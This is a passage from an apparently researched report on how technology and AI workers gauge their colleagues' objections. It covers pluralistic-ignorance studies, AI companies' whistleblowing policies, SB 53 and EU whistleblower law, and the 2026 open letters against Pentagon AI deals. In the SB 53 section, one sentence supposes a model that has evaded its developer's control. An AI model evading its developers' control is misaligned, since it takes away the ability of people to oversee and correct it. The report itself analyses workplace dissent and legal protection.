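The effect on behaviour is much less certain. In the uninformed rooms, 12.6 per cent of women reported that a roommate had told offensive sexual jokes or made demeaning comments about their competence. The figure was 3.7 percentage points lower in the informed rooms, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.37). Informed recruits were 2.1 points less likely to report stepping in when they witnessed harassment, from a base of 6.7 per cent, though this too could be chance.

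Folke and colleagues suggested that their measurements may have hidden a real improvement. Women who had learned to see jokes as harassment might remember and report more of them, and if harassment did fall, recruits had fewer occasions to step in. When everyone judged the same imaginary incident, informed recruits agreed more strongly that the victim should file a complaint (by 0.17 standard deviations). This supports the suggestion, but it is again evidence about attitudes. The experiment was also too small. It was designed to detect an effect of 0.26 standard deviations on harassment, but the estimate was less than half that. Testing reliably for an effect of that size would need roughly five times as many recruits.

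How the recruits received the information may matter too. Each read it alone on a phone before knowing who their roommates would be. A recruit who later heard an offensive joke could know that many of his peers disapproved of such jokes without knowing whether the others in the room had learned the same thing. He was in a position like Ana's after the private message, when she knew the true number of objectors and still built the feature. The Princeton students heard about the misperception together, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this explains their different results.

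Telling engineers what their colleagues think could lead some to overestimate a view they had underestimated, as may have happened with some military recruits. Of the recruits who read the result of an earlier survey, 92 per cent accepted that most recruits think sexualised jokes should have no place in the military. The survey had not shown this, since only 44 per cent had agreed even that such jokes can be harassment. *Combating Tolerance for Sexual Harassment With Information*, the researchers' own summary in FREE Policy Briefs, also described the 44 per cent as a majority.

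### Whether engineers would make the same mistake

Engineers might not underestimate their colleagues' commitments. One reason is the false consensus effect, in which people assume that others share their views. If most engineers at a firm object to a practice, they should therefore expect many of their colleagues to object too.

Whether this removes the gap depends on how people project their views. Let *t* be the share of engineers who hold a commitment, and suppose everyone moves their guess from *t* towards their own position by a fraction *k* of the distance. Those who hold the commitment guess *t* + *k*(1 − *t*), and the rest guess *t* − *kt*. The average guess is then *t*[*t* + *k*(1 − *t*)] + (1 − *t*)[*t* − *kt*], which equals *t*. If *t* is 80 per cent and *k* is one half, the committed engineers guess 90 per cent, the others guess 40 per cent, and the average guess is the correct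 80 per cent. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* makes the more general point that such errors cancel out across a group, whereas pluralistic ignorance is an error in the average.

People can project their own views onto colleagues and still underestimate how many share them. Suppose 80 per cent of engineers hold a commitment. If they guessed that 55 per cent of engineers held it, and the others guessed 30 per cent, each group would be projecting its own view, but the average guess would be only 50 per cent. The climate survey shows a similar pattern between countries. Where more people were willing to pay, guesses about others were higher, but on average they were still far too low. The false consensus effect is a greater danger to an engineer whose commitment few colleagues share, because she may speak up expecting support that isn't there.

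A firm's staff are also partly self-selected. People who object to weapons seldom apply to weapons makers, and those who come to object often leave. If the remaining engineers think alike, each can judge the others' views fairly well from their own. Many of the AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought their coworkers shared their views, although nobody checked. But people with a common outlook can still misjudge one another. The review describes a vegetarian student dormitory whose residents misjudged one another's support for strict eating rules, partly because of one very conspicuous vegan. Engineers who all joined a firm because they believe in its product could similarly misjudge how many of their colleagues would accept a particular use of customers' data.

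Internal chat is another reason for doubt. An engineer at a large technology firm can read what hundreds of colleagues write about a controversial project, and Princeton students in 1993 had no equivalent. Chat helps people discover that others object, as the internal blog post about Project Maven did at Google, but it is a poor way to estimate how many. On social media, according to the review, a small minority of extreme users produces most of the political content. Chat could also make objectors seem fewer than they are, if they don't post because they fear that managers are reading.

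People also overestimate how clearly they express themselves, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency. The review cites evidence that managers think their negative feedback is clearer than it is. An engineer who asks in a meeting, "Are we sure users will be comfortable with this?" may believe she has objected, while her colleagues hear a question about design. If several engineers ask such questions, each may think she was the only one to raise an ethical concern. This could happen even in a small team that talks every day, and it would be more likely when engineers disguise their objections, as some described doing in Widder and colleagues' interviews.

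Some of these errors may fade over time. The gap at Princeton shrank by two thirds within months, even among students who had not heard about it. In Switzerland, according to the review, researchers found pluralistic ignorance about a new and controversial policy on same-sex parents but not about an older one on working mothers. By analogy, engineers may know where their colleagues stand on long-debated matters such as tracking users, but know much less about their views on a product the firm announced last month. More contact between colleagues will not help, however, if everyone keeps hiding their opinion.

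### A study that would measure the gap

A single firm could provide the first real measurement. In a hypothetical example, researchers ask all 200 engineers at a firm whether it is wrong to build a feature that shares users' locations without telling them, and 80 per cent say that it is. The engineers also guess what percentage of the 200 will say so. Their average guess is 50 per cent, which is 30 percentage points too low. To separate false consensus from pluralistic ignorance, the researchers would also report the average guess of the 160 who said it was wrong.

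Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a guide to surveys by its psychology students, stresses that the people who answer must represent the whole group. At a firm of known size, researchers can calculate how much the missing answers matter. If 150 of the 200 reply and 120 of them hold the commitment, the true share lies between 60 per cent (if none of the other 50 hold it) and 85 per cent (if all of them do). An average guess of 50 per cent would then be at least 10 points too low. Exaggeration is harder to rule out. If a quarter of the 160 said yes only to look good, the true share would be 60 per cent and the gap would be 10 points instead of 30.

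The engineers should also estimate their colleagues' average guess. If they expect it to be 40 per cent, each thinks that the others see even less support than she does, and would have little reason to expect them to act. Telling every engineer the true figure in private should raise their own guesses to about 80 per cent but leave their estimates of their colleagues' guesses low. Announcing the figure at a meeting should raise both. The researchers could check whether it did by repeating the questions afterwards, which would avoid the puzzle at Princeton, where behaviour differed between the groups but beliefs did not.

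They would then randomly assign teams to private disclosure, public disclosure or none, and record who spoke up later. They would assign whole teams because an engineer who heard the announcement would tell teammates. Every team could face the same decision, such as a scheduled review of the location feature. Because Folke and colleagues had trouble with self-reports, an observer who did not know which teams had heard the result could count the engineers who objected.

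Two hundred engineers would be enough to measure a 30-point gap but too few for this experiment. With 100 in each of two groups, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 20 points (2.8 × √(0.25 × 2/100)). Detecting a 10-point difference would take four times as many people, and more still because teammates influence one another, so the study would need several firms.

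Managers might hesitate to allow it, and engineers would need protection. Announcing that all eight members of a team objected would expose each of them, so the researchers should publish only the figure for the whole firm. They would also have to commit in advance to announcing whatever they found. At a firm where only 20 per cent held the commitment and the average guess was 50 per cent, learning the true figure might lead some engineers who had been about to object to keep quiet.

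## Reporting channels, confidentiality agreements and legal protection

An engineer who knows that most of her colleagues share her objection still has to decide whom to tell and needs some idea of what will happen to her afterwards. Company policies, employment contracts and whistleblower laws set out the formal answers. These documents are good evidence of what a company has promised or a legislature has required, but not of whether staff know the rules or trust the people who apply them.

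### Which companies have published their policies

In July 2025 AIWI, which collects cases and campaigns for whistleblowers, began asking AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. According to the campaign's main page, *AI Companies*, OpenAI was the only one of six companies to have done so. The other five were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI. *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, also found a full public policy only at OpenAI that month.

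Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a whistleblowing policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) noted that separate policies, which the company had not published, deal with other misconduct.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most recent count, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It covers nine companies, including all six of AIWI's, and lists public whistleblowing policies only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Among AIWI's six, the number of companies with a public policy had therefore risen from one in July 2025 to two, or to one and a half if a partial policy counts as half.

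A company without a public policy may still have an internal one. Google's code of conduct describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation, and Meta has a whistleblower policy that only the people it covers can read. But applicants cannot compare internal policies before they accept a job, and outside experts cannot point out gaps in them.

### Two policies compared

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a 13-page revision dated 12 January, is much broader than Anthropic's. The table's details of Anthropic's policy come from AIWI's description of the December 2025 version, which Anthropic has since revised.

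| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Breaches of law or company policy, and any good-faith concern that the technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives a report | For misconduct, a manager, HR, Legal or Compliance, among others; for AI safety, Compliance if normal discussion fails; an anonymous line for both | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer; an anonymous line |
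| Protection from retaliation | Bans it, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, and may check for it 30 to 45 days after some investigations close | Bans it, and describes internal reports of a breach as legally protected |
| Published outcomes | None | None, though the company promises monitoring and reviews |

OpenAI's policy sets out different processes for reports of misconduct and concerns about AI safety. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, after an investigator has gathered documents and interviewed those involved. For a safety concern, the Compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can escalate the concern as far as a board committee, but under the policy this review is not a formal investigation and has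 no deadline.

This matters most when an engineer objects to something her managers already know about and have approved. She may be told only that the people who approved it had the authority to. Even so, the policy improves on OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), in which "AI safety" meant breaches of laws, regulations or company policies. An engineer can now report a danger that breaks no rule and still be covered by the company's promise not to retaliate.

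It is unclear how much employees can rely on that promise. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the revision fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. It also warned that an internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless its text provides for them, and that most American technology workers have contracts that let their employer dismiss them at will. OpenAI's policy also gives employees no way to appeal an outcome they disagree with.

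The Future of Life Institute scored the companies' policies on 29 items, and Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. These differences are too small to mean much. Google's score relies on its answers to the Institute's survey, which staff and outsiders cannot check against a public policy. The Institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although according to OpenAI's policy, Compliance can write back to anonymous reporters without learning who they are.

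All nine companies scored 0 for measuring whether their reporting systems work, for example by tracking retaliation and the satisfaction of people who report. Firms in other industries are more open. AIWI cites a 2024 study which found that 54 per cent of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Volkswagen now publishes such figures too, according to the Institute.

Publishing outcome figures could encourage engineers who think speaking up is futile, and engineers could also learn from them how many colleagues share their concerns. Suppose 30 of a firm's 200 engineers each use an anonymous line to object to the same feature. Compliance knows that 30 people object, but each of the 30 knows only of her own objection. If the firm published the number, all 200 would know it and know that the others could read it too.

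Anthropic also has an internal forum where staff can share general concerns and suggest safety improvements. If everyone at the company can read the posts, the forum could show employees more of what their colleagues think than a confidential line could, though only about concerns people are willing to post.

### What insiders say about the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies and reported that a large share did not know of their company's internal whistleblowing system or did not understand it. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing, or that the system was a trap. In an anonymous survey, one insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider said that managers automatically heard about anyone who took training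 on how to report.

If that is true, an employee at that company could not learn about the channel without appearing to have something to report. A public policy avoids this problem because she can read it at home.

AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how large the "large share" was. It also campaigns for companies to improve these systems, so insiders who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to it. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some staff distrust the channels, but they cannot show how common this is.

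A newer survey could provide better numbers. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. Any employee of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI or xAI can take part. The core section takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

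Anonymity will make the results hard to interpret. Respondents don't have to name their employer or answer every question. To exclude outsiders, AIWI recruits through selected routes, includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes inconsistent responses. It also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion", although the same page promises that it collects no metadata. A cautious engineer might notice the contradiction and decline to take part. None of these checks would make the respondents representative. AIWI's listed topics also don't include what respondents think their colleagues believe, so the survey may reveal much about fear and futility but little about pluralistic ignorance.

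Distrust of internal channels may be reasonable. AIWI reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. But most whistleblowers report internally first, including about 75 per cent of those who received SEC awards in 2021. If the same share of all whistleblowers did so, those who reported internally first would face about six times the risk of retaliation that the others face ((0.95/0.75) ÷ (0.05/0.25) ≈ 6.3). This is a rough estimate, because award recipients are unusually successful. Part of the difference must arise because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it never hears about.

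### How exit agreements hide what people think

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused to promise not to criticise the company risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned as pay. The Information reported that whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate, and that OpenAI has since removed the policy. The dispute helped prompt the "right to warn" letter of June 2024.

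Insiders also complained that OpenAI's confidentiality terms seemed to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such disclosures.

A non-disparagement agreement affects the people who stay as well as the person who signs. Suppose 100 people leave a company, 40 of them over safety, and 20 of those 40 would say so publicly if they were free to. Without an agreement, 80 people would leave silently, and 20 of them (25 per cent) would have left over safety. If an agreement silences all 100, that share rises to 40 per cent, but colleagues who don't know about the agreement will still guess 25 per cent. They will underestimate how many former colleagues shared their concerns, and may conclude that their own views are unusual. Colleagues who know about the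 agreement will not make this mistake, but they can no longer learn anything from a quiet departure.

Confidentiality agreements stop people from sharing protected information whether or not it reflects badly on the company. Under OpenAI's revised policy (OpenAI, 2026), current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Companies have good reasons for such rules, but a current employee who is worried about an unreleased model may be unable to explain why to a former colleague, who cannot say whether she left over the same problem.

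Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, whereas Meta has enforced one against a former director who wrote a memoir about the company.

### Does the law protect reports of lawful dangers?

Whistleblower laws typically protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. They leave out many disputes that trouble engineers, because a company may break no law by building a censored search engine or releasing a model its own staff think is dangerous.

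California has gone further than any other American state in protecting whistleblowers. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) wrote that section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code already protected any employee who reported a violation of law to the government or inside the company. They urged the state to also protect employees who reported serious dangers that broke no law or company policy. They argued that protecting only reports of broken company policies would give companies a reason to adopt weak policies.

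The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, partly follows this advice. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), which reproduces the text, these companies may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or use a contract to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* summarises the threshold for such a risk as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

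SB 53 covers dangerous but lawful conduct only when the danger is catastrophic. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers the same danger has to rely on other laws. Section 1102.5 still protects her if she reports a violation of the Act, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. A feature that secretly shares users' locations would probably fall far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic danger, however many engineers thought it wrong, so to be protected for reporting it they would need to believe that it broke a privacy law.

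The requirement for reasonable cause is a further obstacle where work is compartmentalised, because an engineer who sees one part of a system may have only a suspicion. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig has argued that good faith, a lower standard, would be simpler for employees.

The Act protects disclosures to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or colleagues without that authority. An engineer who asks a teammate whether he is worried too would need protection from another law, even though she may be unwilling to report anything until she has asked him.

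Some of the Act's other rules could still help staff learn about the channels. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists an annual written notice of rights, which employees must acknowledge. Since everyone receives the notice, each employee can expect her colleagues to know their rights too. Companies must also provide an anonymous channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary of reports. The directors will learn from these summaries how many people have raised concerns, but the Act does not require the company to tell the rest of the staff.

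Enforcement will depend partly on expertise. An official who hears that a model has evaded its developer's control must be able to judge whether this is true, as Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* pointed out. The Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including the AI Act. The EU opened a secure reporting tool for AI whistleblowers in November 2025. The directive protects more people than SB 53 does. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders among those protected. According to the appendix, the law may also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

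But the directive covers breaches of EU law, so a danger that violates no EU rule generally falls outside it. National law can go further. OpenAI's appendix for Ireland lists actions that endanger health, safety or the environment among the wrongdoing that Irish law covers. Irish law might therefore protect an engineer in Dublin for a report that would not qualify in another member state.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some bipartisan support, but Congress had not passed it by late January 2026, according to AIWI. The bill is meant to protect whistleblowers who raise safety concerns that existing statutes leave out, including concerns about some dangerous but lawful conduct. How much of that conduct it would cover depends on how it defines danger. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst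 at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a law framed around public health might cover some catastrophic risks but not less familiar ones, such as highly persuasive AI systems.

Federal incentives currently favour reports of crime. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise, describes a Department of Justice programme under which people who report misconduct unknown to the government can receive part of the money it recovers. Debevoise warned that employees may therefore go to the department before they tell their employer. Beri and Baker concluded from their 30 cases that financial rewards would make an AI whistleblower programme more effective. The department's programme would pay nothing to an engineer worried about a lawful product, because she has no crime to report.

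## Open letters and petitions by technology workers

An engineer who signs an open letter tells her colleagues that she objects, as well as the few people at her company she would reach through a confidential channel. Because signing is an action, and sometimes one that puts her job at risk, it is usually better evidence of commitment than a survey answer. A letter can also create common knowledge among its readers if each knows that the others have seen the same signatures.

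Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after the 2018 petition, but the project continued. Beatrice Nolan reports in *Fortune* that Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage (*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026).

The "right to warn" letter of June 2024, which followed the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, had 13 signers. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, the New York Post (2024) reported. The signers asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who raise safety concerns, to support an anonymous way of alerting regulators and the public, and to allow open criticism that reveals no trade secrets. So few signers can't show how common their views were, but they were asking for conditions in which more of their colleagues could say what they thought.

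### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 Anthropic was refusing to drop the restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose and threatened to label the company a "supply-chain risk", which the government had previously done only to foreign firms. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the time.

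Employees of those two companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to stand together and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others ..." they added (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*). They described the letter's purpose as "shared understanding and solidarity" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026).

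The signers described a coordination problem. Each company might refuse if its rivals did, but a company that refused alone could lose the contract to them and also be punished. By signing, employees could show one another and their executives that people at both companies wanted their employers to refuse. But the executives were handling the negotiations, and employees could not tell Google's executives what OpenAI's executives would do.

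Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter in solidarity with Anthropic, organised by people outside both companies who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. The organisers verified that each signer currently worked at Google or OpenAI, and they let signers withhold their names from the public. About half did so, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Without verification, outsiders could have inflated the count and managers could have dismissed it. But the organisers presumably needed proof of employment even from anonymous signers, so those signers had to trust strangers with information that could have harmed their careers.

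On the evening of Thursday 26 February, Axios counted more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Lee (2026) reported 176 and 47 on Friday. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) put the figures at 573 and 93 by Saturday, so the total had roughly tripled in two days. It was close to 900 by 10 March.

A threshold model predicts growth this fast if each new signature makes the next person more willing to sign. News coverage could have had the same effect by reaching people who were ready to sign as soon as they heard about the letter. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask signers when they first heard about the letter and whether they waited for others to sign.

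The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that a coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also published a letter. The same person could have supported more than one of these letters, so adding up the signatures could overstate the number of objectors.

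OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that Friday that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. The signers had asked for a joint refusal, but hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected. Altman has said he is confident that the contract rules out mass surveillance in the United States and lethal autonomous weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, was not satisfied and resigned. Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) reports that, after dissent from staff and a boycott by customers, Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

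In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a court brief in a personal capacity in support of Anthropic. Signing a legal filing by name takes more courage than signing anonymously, but the employees were opposing the government's treatment of Anthropic and did not ask the court to stop their own employers' military work.

### The day Google signed

On Monday 27 April, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. Many worked at DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory (News India Times, *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*). They made the kind of ethical commitment the professional codes ask for, writing that their closeness to the technology "creates a responsibility to highlight and prevent its most unethical and dangerous uses"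 (CBS News, *Hundreds of Google workers urge CEO to refuse classified AI work*).

They argued that once a model runs on a classified network, the people who built it can't see what it does, so harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The organisers said Google had proposed contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* reported that employees considered such terms unenforceable.

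Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that Monday, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", according to a single anonymous source cited in The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that Google cannot veto the government's operational decisions and must adjust its safety filters on request. A Google spokesperson said the company still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. The spokesperson called the deal a "responsible approach" to supporting national security in CNET's *Google Moves Forward With Pentagon AI Deal Despite Employee Pushback*.

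The April letter is a poor test of whether letters work, because the contract was probably almost finished when Pichai received it. But the company must already have known about the objection, because 573 of its employees had signed the joint letter about two of the same uses by the end of February.

The April letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan anonymously. The researcher also said that some colleagues had never heard of the letter, and that many did not know about the deal because Google had not clearly told its staff. The letter could not create common knowledge among employees who did not know it existed. Laura Nolan, the engineer who left Google over Maven, told the reporter that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

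Some researchers objected publicly under their own names. Alex Turner of DeepMind wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, and his colleague Andreas Kirsch said he was "incredibly ashamed", as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported.

### A letter that employers endorsed

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest of that year's letters on AI policy. The number later rose to 1,171. The signers warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace" this work. The letter was not aimed at any particular opponent, and its signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,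 and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) nevertheless presented the letter as a call for an immediate slowdown. An engineer who saw only the headline would think her colleagues had agreed to more than they had.

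John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". After the letter, researchers at rival companies could all know that more than 1,000 of their peers wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many would want to use it, or when. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", which goes further than the request he signed. The signature count does not distinguish Gao or Schulman from somebody who merely thought the tools might be useful.

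OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter, so their employees risked little by signing it. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what they would sacrifice for a commitment than named signatures on the April letter, which opposed a contract the signers' employer wanted.

When managers favour a letter, staff may feel pressure to sign. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. Some were loyal to him and some wanted to protect the value of their shares, but others may have signed to avoid being among the few who hadn't.

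The July letter did not solve the companies' coordination problem. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that six weeks later, researchers and executives were still asking governments and rivals to restrain the race. A company could endorse a request to the government without committing to change its own plans. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly criticised the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. These colleagues probably took a greater risk than they would have by signing the July letter.

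### What a signature count shows

If the organisers have checked the signatures, a count shows the minimum number of people who were willing to sign. Dividing it by the number of employees gives their share of the workforce. Lee reported that Google had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, which can be used to compare four letters its staff signed in 2026. Two of them concerned other matters. *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) covered a union campaign about job security, and *Google staff push back on cutting off Search for schools* (Constantin, 2026) described a union petition about schools.

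| Request to Google's management | Signatures from Google staff | Share of 187,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to allow mass surveillance and autonomous killing (28 February) | 573 | 0.3 per cent |
| Refuse classified military work (early May) | About 1,000 | 0.5 per cent |
| Protect staff from layoffs (July) | 4,500 | 2.4 per cent |
| Stop cutting off Search for schools that turn off AI tools (November) | More than 540 | 0.3 per cent |

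Axios reported an estimate that OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees, so its 93 signers in February were more than 0.9 per cent of its staff, or about three times Google's share. Google's total includes many salespeople, lawyers and others who have little to do with AI models, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's engineers were more committed. A fairer comparison would use only the staff who build the models. No single percentage makes sense for the July letter on pacing AI, because its signers came from several companies of very different sizes.

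The roughly 99.5 per cent of Google's employees who did not sign the April letter did not necessarily support the contract. Suppose a fifth of Google's 187,000 employees heard about a letter. If half of those 37,400 people agreed with it, and one in 20 of those who agreed signed, it would have 935 signatures. It would have the same number if only a tenth agreed and one in four of them signed.

People who agree with a letter's aim can have many reasons not to sign. Some of Google's staff may have opposed autonomous weapons but thought that refusing all classified work went too far. Others may have feared for their jobs or expected Pichai to ignore them. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), the organiser JS Tan said that many people at large technology companies were upset with their employers' politics. His co-author Clarissa Redwine said the question was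 whether workers would organise now that the risk was higher and the labour market no longer favoured them. Both are trying to unionise the industry, which gives them a motive to believe in hidden support, so their account is better evidence that such support exists than of how widespread it is.

At least 4,500 Google employees signed the petition to senior executives about layoffs that July, so a general fear of signing anything cannot be the only reason the April letter had far fewer signatures. But the union may have reached more people, and employees could reasonably think that opposing a military contract was more dangerous than asking for severance pay. They also had more to gain personally from job protection.

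Signature counts can also overstate how many employees share a concern. More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a 2025 letter warning that the company's approach to AI would damage "democracy, our jobs, and the earth" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). Someone worried only about her job could sign it, so the total does not measure concern about democracy. The organisers' page, AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, separately lists more than 4,000 "solidarity signers". Counting them as employees would overstate the number of employee signers about fivefold.

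### What colleagues learn from an anonymous signature

Suppose 100 people at a company of 1,000 sign a letter, half of them anonymously. Ana reads it and finds Ben, who sits next to her, among the 50 names. She now knows that he objects, can ask whether he would refuse a task with her, and has some evidence that he would take a risk. She learns from the 50 anonymous signatures only that more people object than those who gave their names. She cannot tell whether any of the anonymous signers are on her team, and she has no way to approach them.

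If everyone reads the letter, the total of 100 can be common knowledge while half the objectors remain anonymous. That total may persuade Ana that her view is not unusual, but it would not be enough for the eight engineers who each needed four companions, because they had to know that those companions could refuse the same task.

An anonymous signature may be better evidence of private belief than a named one, because the signer wins no admiration from colleagues and need not sign to satisfy a manager who is checking the list. Anonymity also lets people with more to lose take part, such as engineers whose visas depend on their jobs. But an engineer who hides her name from her employer may also be unwilling to refuse work openly, since that would identify her.

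Organisers can describe signers without naming them. According to L'Orient Today, the organisers of the April letter said that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents had signed it. A junior engineer could infer that some managers shared her objection, but not whether her own manager did.

### Do letters change decisions?

The Maven petition at Google is the usual example of a successful letter, but staff also refused work and resigned, and nobody knows whether signatures alone would have been enough. Two years later, more than 1,600 Google employees asked the company to stop selling technology to the police, and it said it would not (Fortune, 2020).

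Even the 2018 success was temporary. After the Maven protest, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge, as The Next Web recounted. The petition may have kept Google away from some military work for several years, but it did not bind later managers.

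By 2026 Google also had more reason to reject its employees' request, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms and the government had punished Anthropic for refusing them. Current and former employees told Beatrice Nolan that staff had lost leverage since 2018, which Laura Nolan attributed to cost-cutting and layoffs.

A small group of AI researchers seems to have kept more of its leverage. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported that the best researchers were so scarce that companies had offered some of them pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California.

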